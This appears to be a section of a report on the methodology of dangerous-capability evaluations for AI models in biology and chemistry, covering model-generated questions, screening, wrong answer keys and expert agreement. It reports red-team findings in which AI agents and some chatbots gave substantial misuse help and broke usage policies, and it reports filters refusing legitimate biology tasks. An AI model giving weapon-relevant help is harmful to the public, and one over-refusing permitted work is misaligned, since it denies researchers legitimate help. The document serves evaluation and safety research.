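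Using a stronger model to write the questions isn't a complete solution. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the share of questions that failed quality checks ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5-mini to 14.1% for a Qwen model, but the correlation between how well a model answered questions and how well it wrote them was only 0.37.

Wrong answer keys are a particular problem when the tested model is more accurate than the model that generated the questions, because it loses marks for answering correctly where the generator was wrong. Generated questions therefore tend to understate the risk from newer, stronger models, and they may overstate the risk from the generator and related models.

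Evaluators can avoid some of this by starting from an answer they already trust. When OpenAI had o3 insert errors into laboratory procedures, the original procedure supplied the correction, so o3 didn't have to solve the problem. It still had to know that the change would cause a failure, because otherwise there would be no real error to correct.

Tests written by language models often rank models much as human-written tests do. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.953 between the two, at a cost of half a cent per question. Yuan and colleagues later used the same method with a wider range of generators and got correlations of only 0.65 to 0.79. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't be enough for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because developers compare scores with a fixed pass mark. If errors in the answer key lower every model's score by 10 points, the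 ranking stays the same, but a model that should score 65% gets 55% and falls below a pass mark of 60%.

### Refusals and familiar hazards

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a request to write a test question about weapons can look like one. No published figure appears to exist for how often models refuse to write such questions. In the closest evidence, Wintermute and colleagues found that models refused between 7% and 74% of legitimate biology tasks. Most of these refusals came from the companies' filters, which apparently reacted to the wording of the requests. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks before they reached GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused another 4%.

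A language model's refusals to write some questions can unintentionally change what a test covers. If an evaluator requests equal numbers of questions on mild, serious and extreme hazards, and the model refuses 10%, 40% and 80% of these requests respectively, the finished set will be 53% mild, 35% serious and 12% extreme. The evaluator can detect this by counting the refusals.

Questions milder than the evaluator wanted are harder to spot because the software counts them as successes. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes a set of 7,745 harmful questions written by a generator. The set's creators chose that generator because it hadn't had safety testing, but it still produced some harmless questions, which people had to remove by hand. Safety training is therefore not the only reason for mild questions.

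A developer can use an internal model that hasn't learned to refuse. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) used such a model to generate conversations about cyberattacks and chemical harm. Most outside evaluators don't have access to one.

Language models also tend to reuse familiar material. Xu and colleagues asked for a range of topics, lengths and styles, but all three models used a less varied vocabulary than human authors did. The problem was worst in languages with little training text. Something similar may happen with obscure laboratory techniques, although nobody seems to have tested this.

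Seeds and filters can narrow the range further. SoSBench starts from hazards that appear in official documents, so it will tend to miss hazards that regulators haven't thought of. Its filter also removes requests that three small models couldn't or wouldn't answer harmfully. Jiang and colleagues reason that stronger models would either refuse these requests or not know the answers. But a much stronger model may know things that the small ones don't, and those cases matter most for dangerous capability. Still, SoSBench covers a wider range of requests than the two older safety tests that Jiang and colleagues compared it with.

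A narrow range of questions can bias a capability test's result in either direction, as proxy items can. Questions about familiar hazards raise the score, but if obscure hazards are left out, the test may miss the most important help a model could give.

### BioVeil MATRIX

In *BioVeil MATRIX*, Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026) tested systems that had helped to write the test. They wanted to know whether AI agents for biology, which can plan a task and use software tools, give more dangerous help than ordinary chatbots. They compared two agents, Biomni and K-Dense Analyst, with ChatGPT 5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1.

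Biomni, K-Dense and Grok 4.1 gave what the researchers call substantial help with the first drafts of the prompts. People then edited the drafts. The researchers scored each system in ten categories of misuse, from 0 for a refusal to 3 for something that resembled a practical workflow:

| System | Helped draft the prompts | Categories scored 2 or 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biomni | Yes | 10 of 10 |
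| K-Dense | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 | Yes | 5 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | No | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 1 of 10 |

Provatas and colleagues emphasise the gap between agents, which scored 2 or 3 in 100% of cases, and chatbots, which did so in 23%. But the systems that helped with the drafts scored 2 or 3 in 25 of 30 cases (83%), while the other two did so in only 2 of 20 (10%). Both agents had helped with the drafts, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from being an agent.

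Helping to draft the prompts could plausibly raise a system's score. A system is unlikely to draft a request that it would refuse, so its drafts will lean towards topics and wording it accepts. Most of the prompts also asked for an analysis with a similar structure, and the scoring gives a 2 to an answer that breaks a problem into abstract steps. If the agents suggested that structure, it may be the one they normally use in their answers.

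However, Grok's result is probably due more to its general permissiveness. On SoSBench, whose prompts came from GPT-4o-mini, the older Grok 3 broke usage policies 84% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-5 and 24% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The agents, too, may be permissive for reasons unrelated to who wrote the prompts. Model-drafted prompts are also defensible here, because the researchers' threat model includes an attacker who uses a chatbot to help write requests.

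Another experiment in the same paper avoids the authorship problem by using WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, which experts wrote. A Biomni model scored 74.6% on its own and 78.5% when it ran as an agent. This comparison is fairer because the underlying model is the same. But the agent could search the web, and WMDP is public, so the agent may have found some of the answers online. The experiment measures knowledge, so it can't show whether agents are more willing to help with misuse.

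The human editors could fix unclear wording and factual mistakes, and they deliberately removed content that might have been useful to an attacker. They could also have rewritten a prompt that obviously suited one system. They were much less likely to notice a topic that all three systems omitted, since no draft would have mentioned it. Better wording also does not change which scenarios the systems proposed.

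Provatas and colleagues have withheld the prompts for safety reasons, so outsiders can't check how much the drafting mattered. The researchers could test this by having ChatGPT and Claude draft a second set and scoring all five systems on it. If the two agents still scored 2 or 3 in every category, the case against them would be much stronger.

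## How screening the questions changes what the score means

Authors usually write far more questions than a finished test contains, and a series of screens removes the rest. These screens can shape the test as much as the authors do. Scale Labs' web page on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard academic test, reports more than 70,000 submissions, and the final version has 2,500 questions. If two very different groups had each written half of the submissions, the screens would still have removed about 96% of the total, and the remaining questions from each group might have looked much alike.

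Three screens matter most for dangerous-capability tests:

| Screen | What it removes | A bread question it would remove | Effect on measured risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Questions that non-experts can answer by searching the web | "How hot should the oven be?" | Usually lowers it |
| Model | Questions that current models already answer | "Why didn't dough made with boiling water rise?" | Lowers it |
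| Sensitivity | Questions that are too dangerous to publish | "How does this bakery make its secret loaf?" | Could go either way |

### What searchers can find

In a search screen, an evaluator gives draft questions to people without the relevant expertise, lets them use the web for a set time, and removes the questions they answer correctly. SecureBio's virology test and the biothreat project both used a version of this. A model provides little uplift by supplying an answer that anyone can look up, which is a good reason to leave the question out.

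The screen tends to remove questions that models answer correctly, so it lowers their scores. Suppose half the questions are searchable, and a model answers 90% of those and 50% of the rest correctly. Removing the searchable questions lowers its score from 70% to 50%. The lower score is a better guide to uplift if the remaining questions require expertise.

Some questions that survive screening won't test useful knowledge. A photograph of a split loaf with the question "What went wrong?" might survive because only a baker could answer it. "What did a bakery in Ghent charge for rye bread in March 1974?" might survive because the answer is only in one badly scanned newspaper. If that newspaper was in a model's training data, the model gets credit for knowledge that is no use to a baker.

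Ambiguous questions survive for a different reason. If a question has two defensible answers and the searcher finds the one that isn't in the key, the evaluator marks the searcher wrong and keeps the question. The same happens when the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of the drafts have wrong keys, searchers correctly answer 40% of the sound questions, and 97% of the wrongly keyed ones survive. About 8% of the remaining questions then have wrong keys.

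The result also depends on who searches and for how long. If a searcher has a 20% chance of finding a given answer in any ten minutes, she will find 49% of the answers in half an hour and 98% in three hours. A half-hour screen would therefore keep about half of the questions that a patient person could look up in an afternoon, and a model that answered them would seem to give more uplift than it does. Searching is also much easier for someone who knows the right technical term, and an attacker who has spent a month on a project will have learned terms that a newly hired searcher doesn't know.

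Search tools with built-in AI make the comparison harder to interpret. If a search engine puts a model-written answer above the links and the searchers read it, the screening partly removes questions that language models can already answer. The biothreat project avoided this by allowing only tools that weren't based on language models, but a real attacker would have no reason to avoid AI tools. Humanity's Last Exam instead used AI search deliberately. When a model answered a question correctly only with a search tool, a person checked whether the answer was easy to find and removed the question if it was.

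Whether to allow AI in the screening depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Screening without AI leaves questions that measure what language models add to the ordinary web, while screening with AI leaves questions that measure what a new model adds to the tools people already have. Screening with AI can hide a gradual increase in risk. If six successive models each add 5 points over the one before, each step looks minor even though the total increase is 30 points.

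An evaluator can limit these problems by publishing the searchers' backgrounds, tools and time limit, and by giving a more experienced searcher a full day to try a sample of the questions that passed the screening. Specialists should also say which step of the threat model each question bears on, which would remove irrelevant questions such as one about the price of bread in Ghent.

### What current models already answer

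A model screen removes questions that existing models answer correctly. Its main purpose is to keep a test useful, since a test can't be used to compare new models if they all score 95%. It also keeps reviewers from spending expensive hours on questions that are too easy.

Even with perfect answer keys, this screen lowers scores. Suppose an old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a new one answers the same 800 plus half of the other 200. The new model scores 90% on the full set but 50% on the 200 questions that remain after screening. The 50% measures progress since the old model, and a reader who took it as a measure of total knowledge would badly underestimate the new one.

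Wrong answer keys make this worse, because a model that answers a wrongly keyed question correctly appears to have failed. Suppose that authors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys. The screening model answers 80% of the 950 sound questions, so 190 of them remain. It rarely happens to give the same wrong answer as the key, so 97% of the wrongly keyed questions remain as well. The second column shows what happens if the screening model is better and answers 95% of the sound questions:

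| | Screening model answers 80% of sound questions | Screening model answers 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound questions left | 190 | 47.5 |
| Wrongly keyed questions left | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Share of the set with wrong keys | 20% | 51% |
| Highest score for a perfect model | 80% | 49% |

The question writers made the same mistakes in both cases, and only the screening model improved. In general, suppose a share *w* of submissions have wrong keys, a share *k* of those survive screening, and the screening model correctly answers a share *a* of the sound questions. Questions with wrong keys then make up *wk*/(*wk* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)) of the screened set.

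A perfect model can't score above the figures in the last row, and weaker models' scores fall too. In the first case, a model that solves 70% of the remaining sound questions would score 56% and miss a pass mark of 60%, so the test would understate its capability. A pass mark based on the scores of experts who take the same test partly corrects for this, unlike one chosen in advance, because the experts are graded with the same wrong answer keys.

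In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. People had relabelled 50,000 of the photographs for earlier research, so Guo could apply different screens and count the wrong labels that got through. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. Among the photographs that one particular model misclassified, 28% of the labels were wrong, and among the 1,892 that all 66 models in the main group misclassified, 61% were. Only 11% of those 1,892 photographs were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what the designer of a hard test would want.

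The exact rates for photographs won't apply to virology. Wrong labels don't always lower a model's score as much as the calculation suggests. When Guo scored the best model on part of a screened set using strictly corrected labels, its accuracy rose by only 1.0 point, because it also lost the credit it had received for matching wrong labels. If a language model and a question's author had learned the same mistake from the same textbook, the model would get undeserved credit in the same way.

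A model screen can also let through badly written questions. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that multiple-choice questions with writing flaws tend to be harder for language models, so a screen that selects for difficulty will favour them.

The choice of screening model can also affect how tested models rank. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) compared models' rankings before and after screening. A tested model's rank never improved when it shared a base with the screening model, and the paper warns that the screened set can be unfairly hard for such a model. A developer that screens questions with its previous model may therefore make its next one look weaker than a competitor's.

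Questions that one model fails may also be easy for another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from a judicial examination and dropped those that a model could guess from the options alone. Without seeing the remaining 8,128 questions, the screening model scored 20.4%, which is below chance, and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. So a screen for shortcuts can miss many that a stronger model will find, and that model's score would then overstate its knowledge. Screening with several models from different companies should reduce both problems, but it also makes the screen stricter, and in Guo's data a larger share of the questions that passed stricter screens had wrong labels.

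### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam covers general academic knowledge, not hazards, but it is useful for studying this effect because several groups have checked its answers. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI ran an open call for questions, offering $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. A question reached human reviewers only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. About 13,000 submissions passed this screen.

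Fewer than one in five submissions reached reviewers. If nearly all the submissions with wrong answer keys passed the screen, each percentage point of wrong keys among the submissions would have become about five among the questions reviewers saw. The prizes may have made authors less likely to catch their own mistakes. When an author's answer is wrong, every model gives a different answer, which is also what happens when the author has written a question too hard for the models.

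Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the organisers cut the 13,000 to 2,700 public questions and a smaller private set. This should have removed many of the wrong answer keys. However, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers didn't have to spend more than five minutes checking an answer. That is enough time to see whether a question is clear and its explanation plausible, but rarely enough to redo a difficult calculation or search the literature.

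FutureHouse, which wrote ProtocolQA, later used people and AI to check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

In response, Phan and colleagues report a lower figure for biology, chemistry and health. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% counting any answer that at least one expert disputed. They also point out that questions based on research experience are hard to verify by searching the literature. This is a fair objection to the 29%, since a laboratory trick can work even if nobody has published it. But such answers are equally hard to confirm, and the most valuable questions in a dangerous-capability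 test are often based on research experience.

The most thorough check came from Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba that used outside experts and language models to go through the whole test. The results of the different checks are:

| Who checked | Questions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole test | Experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of answers |
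| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | About 29% incorrect or misleading |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 accepted unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 still uncertain |

Many of the revisions counted in the last row affected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't count towards the score, so the change in scores is more informative. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% to 43% after the corrections. On those where the team had changed the question or the answer, it rose from 14% to 52%. Together, these gains imply that the team changed the question or answer for about a quarter of the text-only questions.

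The gains may be somewhat inflated, because Zhai and colleagues also used models to look for errors and suggest fixes. Reviewers were more likely to notice a wrong answer key when models disagreed with it than when models made the same mistake. Still, experts made the final decisions, and a 10-point change would move many models across a pass mark.

None of these checks measured how many keys were wrong before the model screen, so they can't separate the screen's effect from that of careless authors or hurried reviewers. But the screen could easily account for error rates this high. If 3% to 5% of submissions had wrong keys, the screen alone would have raised that share to 16–26%.

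GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, seems to have fewer errors. Two independent experts had to answer each question correctly before it was included. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which uses statistics to look for wrong answer keys, flagged only a few percent of its questions. A flagged question isn't necessarily wrong, and the method may miss some errors, so that percentage isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

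Having experts answer the surviving questions without seeing the key is probably the best check on a model screen, but GPQA's rule would be too strict for tests of rare practical knowledge. Virologists averaged 22.1% on SecureBio's test. If two of them had been required to answer each question correctly, only about 16 of the 322 questions would have survived, assuming each virologist had an independent 22.1% chance on every question. It would be more workable to show the question writer's explanation to any expert who disagrees with the key, and remove the question if the expert still disagrees.

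Statistics can help reviewers decide where to look first. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical signals to flag questions in several tests, and people confirmed serious flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. Reviewing after a screen can work well when the answers are easy to check. To build ImageNet-A, people picked out the clear photographs from those that a model had misclassified. When Guo had an annotator check a sample, about 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. Virology questions are harder to review this way because very few people can tell why an experiment failed.

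Humanity's Last Exam has been corrected repeatedly. In April 2025 its organisers removed errors that readers had reported for a reward, as well as questions that were easy to look up. A separate version, HLE-Rolling, updated in September 2026, includes another year of corrections. Scale Labs describes it as the version to move to when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score beyond which faults in the test hide further progress. If 15.4% of the answers were wrong, that ceiling would be about 85%. The top score on Scale's leaderboard for the original is 54.8%, which would be about 65% of that ceiling.

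HLE-Rolling also replaces some easy questions with harder ones. Corrections raise scores and harder questions lower them, so a model could get the same score on both versions even if each change had a large effect. Test designers could separate the two effects by reporting scores after the corrections but before adding new questions.

### What is too sensitive to ask

A sensitivity screen removes questions that could help an attacker, even if they are accurate. WMDP deleted questions that specialists flagged, and SecureBio left out the virology it considered most hazardous. The case for this screen is strong because a public question and its answer can teach an attacker a little, and a set of them can show which problems need solving.

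A question is sensitive if its answer would help with a difficult step of an attack, and evaluators want to ask it for the same reason. Screening therefore tends to remove the most relevant questions first. Humanity's Last Exam is an extreme case, because Phan and colleagues banned questions about weapons of mass destruction altogether. Even a perfect score on its biology questions wouldn't directly measure whether a model could help with a biological weapon.

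A good score on the remaining questions can't make up for this. Suppose baking a secret loaf takes five steps, and a novice with a model's help has a 90% chance of getting each of the first four right. The last step is secret, so nobody tests the model on it. The novice will succeed about 3% of the time if the model gives him a 5% chance at that step, and about 52% of the time if it gives him an 80% chance. The model's score on the public questions is the same in both cases, so, as with proxy items, it can overstate or understate the risk.

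More cautious reviewing leaves more of the subject unmeasured. If three reviewers each flag 10% of the questions independently, and one flag is enough to remove a question, they will remove 27% of the questions. Real reviewers are likely to flag many of the same questions, so they would remove fewer. But the removed questions would then be concentrated in a few topics, probably the ones where an attacker most needs help.

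Moving sensitive questions to a private set, such as SecureBio's pathogen test, is better than deleting them. An evaluator can then run the same models on both sets and see whether the less sensitive one is a good substitute. Reflection AI's model Beam, for example, ranked nearly as high on the less sensitive virology questions as on the pathogen questions, so the virology questions were a reasonable guide for that model.

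A private set also needs secure storage and trusted staff, which some evaluators don't have. Those evaluators can still publish how many questions they removed at each stage of the threat model, as long as the stages are broad enough not to reveal anything sensitive. A reader who knew that reviewers had removed 2 of 60 questions about planning and 25 of 40 about production would know not to treat a low overall score as reassurance about production.

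## How far experts agree on what counts as uplift

Multiple-choice answers can be scored with an answer key. But when a model writes a free-form answer, or a person writes a plan with a model's help, an expert or an automated grader has to judge whether the result would give an attacker meaningful help. Experts can disagree about this even when they agree on the science.

### Four questions behind one label

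Suppose a home baker asks a model why his loaf is dense. The model replies that he baked the dough too soon, and that next time he should wait until a dent from his finger fills in slowly. Two professional bakers have to label this answer "uplift" or "no uplift". They could disagree over any of four questions:

| Question | Reason to answer "uplift" | Reason to answer "no uplift" |
| --- | --- | --- |
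| Is the answer correct? | The dough hadn't risen for long enough | The yeast was probably stale |
| Would it help? | The short rise was his only mistake | His oven is too cool, so the next loaf will fail anyway |
| Whom would it help? | A beginner, who has never heard of the finger test | Someone who has baked for a year and already uses it |
| Compared with what? | A recipe card that gives only a rising time | A web search whose first result explains the test |

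The bakers could also choose the same label for different reasons. One might answer "no uplift" because she thinks the diagnosis is wrong, and the other because anyone could have found it with a search engine. If the next model gives a better diagnosis, only the first baker will change her label. Disagreements also accumulate across questions. If two bakers have a 90% chance of agreeing on each question, independent of their agreement on the other questions, they will agree on all four only 66% of the time.

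Published definitions usually settle one or two of these questions. Gupta and colleagues specify that the model has to help a non-expert, and the Biothreat Benchmark Generation project specifies that the comparison is with other information tools. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, is more specific. An AI system would cross one of the report's thresholds only if a randomised trial showed that it raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can complete a demanding virology procedure within three months.

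The choice of comparison group can determine what a study can find. In Reflection AI's planning trial, the beginners used either Beam or Kimi K3, and nobody used only a search engine. The trial can therefore show whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3, which is what Reflection AI wanted to know before releasing Beam, but it can't directly show how much either model adds to the web. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Because a search-only group couldn't have scored below zero, the average uplift over web search was at most about 6.6 points for Kimi K3 and 0.4 for Beam. For the one participant who scored 56, the uplift could have been anywhere from zero to 56 points.

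### Measuring agreement

Suppose two experts label the same 100 responses. They agree that 10 are uplift and 70 are not. They disagree on the other 20, and each expert calls 10 of those uplift. Their raw agreement is 80%.

This sounds good, but each expert says "uplift" only 20% of the time, and two people who picked labels at random at that rate would often agree. Both would say "uplift" for 4% of responses and "no uplift" for 64%, which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the experts covered:

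κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The low figure in the example reflects real disagreement, since the experts agreed on only 10 of the 30 responses in which at least one of them saw uplift. If they had agreed on 40 cases of uplift and 40 of no uplift, raw agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would be 0.60. Raw agreement is therefore least informative when uplift is rare. Kappa is imprecise in small samples. With 100 responses, the 95% interval around 0.38 runs from about 0.13 to 0.62.

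Kappa barely reflects the direction of disagreement, which matters a lot for risk decisions. Suppose all 20 disagreements are responses that one expert labels "uplift" and her colleague does not. She now finds uplift in 30 responses and he finds it in 10, so a developer could triple the measured risk by choosing her over him. In the original example, both experts find uplift in 20 responses, so the choice doesn't affect the total. Yet kappa is slightly higher in the lopsided case, at 0.41.

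Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that the raters showed with the disagreement one would expect after shuffling all their ratings:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

In both versions of the example it is about 0.38. It is useful because it works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can count a small difference on a scale as less disagreement than a large one. It is negative when raters disagree more than they would if their ratings were shuffled.

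For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses. One common form, ICC(2,1), describes the reliability of a single rater and counts it as disagreement if one rater gives consistently lower scores:

ICC(2,1) = V(responses) / (V(responses) + V(raters) + V(leftover))

Here V is the variance from each source. Suppose one baker scores five loaves 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and a stricter baker scores each loaf 10 points lower. They rank the loaves in the same order. The variance between loaves is 250 and the variance between bakers is 50, so the ICC is 250/300, or 0.83.

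If the loaves are much more alike, the first baker might give scores of 56, 58, 60, 62 and 64, and the second might again give each loaf 10 points less. The ICC then falls to 0.17, although the bakers disagree by the same amount as before. An evaluator can therefore get a high ICC by including some obviously good and bad responses, and will tend to get a low one if all the responses are similar.

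### Three experts in chemical and biological safety

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three experts in chemical and biological safety to score 50 conversations and 50 single answers from 0 to 100. In the conversations, an automated attacker pressed a model for hazardous information over several rounds, and the experts gave a "defence" score for how well the model resisted. They gave each single answer a "harm" score for how usable its hazardous content was. A high score is therefore reassuring for defence but worrying for harm. The scoring sheets didn't show which model had produced a response or what score the automated grader had given it.

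| | Defence | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability among the experts, ICC(2,1) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Kappa for the experts' overall verdicts | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Each expert's average score | 62.9, 62.1, 51.2 | 46.1, 43.7, 36.3 |
| Automated grader's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Grader's average minus the experts' | +23.8 | +18.4 |

The experts agreed closely by most standards, and sampling error is unlikely to change that, since the 95% intervals for the two ICCs are 0.85–0.95 and 0.76–0.90. But they were rating harm rather than uplift. The harm rubric has scoring levels such as "textbook level" and "common knowledge", so it touches on what people could learn elsewhere, though the experts didn't have to judge whom an answer would help or whether that person could have found it with a search engine. Experts who had to judge those things too would have more to disagree about, so they would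 probably agree less.

One expert scored defence about 11 points below the other two and harm about 9 points below. The low defence scores make the models look less safe, but the low harm scores make their answers look less dangerous, so this expert was not consistently more cautious than the others. Some of the gap may come from how the expert used the scale, scoring in steps of five and never giving full marks on any part of the harm rubric. When Jin and colleagues stretched those harm scores to cover the full range, the ICC rose from 0.85 to 0.91. An evaluator could probably reduce this kind of disagreement by showing experts a few sample answers that deserve full marks.

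The experts agreed least about innovation, meaning whether an answer contained a non-obvious trick or combined ideas from different fields. One expert's scores averaged 9.8 out of 25, while the other two experts' averaged about 4. Alpha for innovation was 0.54, compared with 0.82 for the harm score as a whole. Innovation made up only a quarter of the harm score, so the overall alpha reflects little of this disagreement. The disagreement could matter a great deal for a decision like Anthropic's about its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

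### The same ranking with different verdicts

The experts' averages show that people can rank responses alike and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Jin and colleagues don't set a threshold for harm, but if a developer had set one at an average of 40, two of the experts would have rated these answers above it and the third below it.

The number of disputed responses depends on how many score near the threshold. If the threshold is 50 and one expert always scores 10 points lower than her colleague, they disagree about every response he scores at least 50 but less than 60. That is a tenth of the responses if his scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If half of his scores fall between 50 and 60, they disagree about half, even though they rank the responses identically. The choice of expert therefore matters most to a developer whose model is near its threshold.

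The automated grader's scores in *FUSE* were even further from the experts' scores than the experts' were from one another. The grader ranked the responses in roughly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm, but it scored them about 24 points higher on defence and 18 points higher on harm. It therefore rated the models' defences as stronger, and their answers as more dangerous, than the experts did.

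The gap depends on the response, so a developer couldn't fix this by subtracting the average gap of 23.8 points from every score. The grader's defence score was typically 3.5 points too high for conversations that most experts considered safe, but 46 points too high for those they considered unsafe. After the subtraction, the safe conversations would score about 20 points too low and the unsafe ones about 22 points too high. The pattern reverses for harm scores, where the grader came within about 2 points of the experts on the worst answers but typically scored the mildest ones about 32 points too high.

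The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might do much better. Jin and colleagues use its scores only to rank models, which seems reasonable given the correlations. Using them to decide whether a single model has passed a threshold would be harder to defend.

### Psychiatrists who disagreed

Experts in another field agreed far less. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential for harm. They had detailed descriptions of every score and discussed practice ratings in a 90-minute training session.

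The overall ICC(2,1) was 0.27, and no single quality exceeded 0.30. By the researchers' convention, anything below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent, so agreement was poor among these psychiatrists and excellent among the experts in *FUSE*. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the reliability only to 0.53, which counts as fair.

The experts also tended to disagree more about more serious cases. Their ratings varied by an average of 0.60 points on answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on answers that risked punishing behaviour related to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference is small on a five-point scale but unlikely to be due to chance. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although in their figures disagreement was very slightly higher for answers that might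 reinforce hallucinations.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described what they looked for. The first began by asking whether an answer could hurt someone. The second worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and not try again. The third cared most about cultural context, and wanted the model to tell users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. These views had a large effect on the ratings for boundaries and disclaimers. The third psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. The first gave 170 answers a 4, and the third gave 163 of those a 2. Alpha for this quality was −0.20, so the psychiatrists disagreed more than they would have if their ratings had been shuffled.

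It is less clear whether the third psychiatrist also saw the most danger. The paper interprets this person's high harm ratings that way, but it also says 5 is the best score on every scale, which would mean that high ratings indicate less danger.

There are good reasons to doubt that weapons experts would disagree this much. Whether a laboratory procedure works can in principle be tested, whereas a psychiatrist reading one message can't see how a patient will be doing in six months. The statistics may also exaggerate the difference. The psychiatrists' average ratings ranged from 3.6 to 4.2, which suggests many of the answers were decent and fairly similar, and similar responses lower the ICC, as the second set of loaves did. The conversations in *FUSE* varied more. The grader classed 31 as safe, 11 as borderline and 8 as unsafe. Each study also had only three raters, so three others might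 have given quite different results.

However, part of an uplift judgement does resemble psychiatry. Training in chemistry doesn't settle whether a frightened beginner would persist after a vague answer, or how large a risk is tolerable, because these are questions about people and values. Experts probably agree less about uplift than the experts in *FUSE* agreed about usable content, and more than the psychiatrists agreed about good advice, but neither study measured agreement about uplift.

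### Scores that depend on one expert

Some developers have relied on a single expert, which makes it impossible to calculate agreement between experts. OpenAI used an early version of its o1 model to grade answers to Gryphon Scientific's long-form questions, and compared the model's grades with those of one trusted biosecurity expert. It then adjusted the rubric and the grader in response to the expert's feedback.

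This process can catch the grader's obvious mistakes, but it also fits the grader to one person's standards. If OpenAI's expert were like the strict expert in *FUSE*, the grader would give every later model harm scores about 9 points lower than the other two experts would. The check would still look successful, because the grader's scores would match the expert's. A second expert who hadn't helped adjust the grader could expose the problem.

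Reflection AI had one expert score all 20 plans in its trial. Using a single expert is reasonable for comparing two groups, since the same strictness applies to both. It gives weaker support to Reflection AI's other conclusion, that neither model gives beginners material uplift, because that depends on how low the scores are. The expert gave 17 of the 20 plans a zero. Those 17 may all have been hopeless, but a more lenient expert might have found something of value in a few of them. At an hour per plan, a second expert would have taken 20 hours to score them all. Reflection AI does treat the trial as only one piece of evidence and acknowledges that it was too small for statistical significance.

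### Disagreement about the risk itself

Experts who agree that a model provides uplift may still disagree about how much danger follows. Righetti tried to estimate the danger for one threat model, in which an individual or very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. The estimate multiplies six quantities, including the number of people with the necessary resources, the share who would try, and the share who would succeed in the laboratory.

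Disagreements between experts grow when their figures are multiplied together. If one expert's figure for each of the six quantities is twice another's, their final estimates differ by a factor of 64.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) then made their own estimates. The table shows what they expected before and after AI systems pass two thresholds, assuming no new safeguards. The first is the laboratory threshold for graduates, and the second concerns planning an attack.

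| | Chance of such an epidemic per year | Expected deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Righetti | 0.15%, rising to 1.0% | 2,000, rising to 14,000 |
| Median of all 11 reviewers | 0.1%, rising to 0.6% | 2,000, rising to 8,000 |
| Median of the six experts | 0.2%, rising to 0.6% | 5,000, rising to 7,000 |

The medians are fairly close, but individual experts disagreed widely. For some quantities, one expert's entire 90% range lay above another's. Uncertainty also grew as the estimates moved further from biology. The typical range spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths after the thresholds, where it ran from 500 to 550,000.

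The similarity of the medians is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's own figures and reasoning, which Righetti says may have anchored them. They also came from a small field, and half had links to organisations whose questions developers use: Gary Ackerman led the biothreat project, Rocco Casagrande owns Gryphon Scientific, and Jon Laurent works at FutureHouse. However, Righetti deliberately chose experts whose published views differed.

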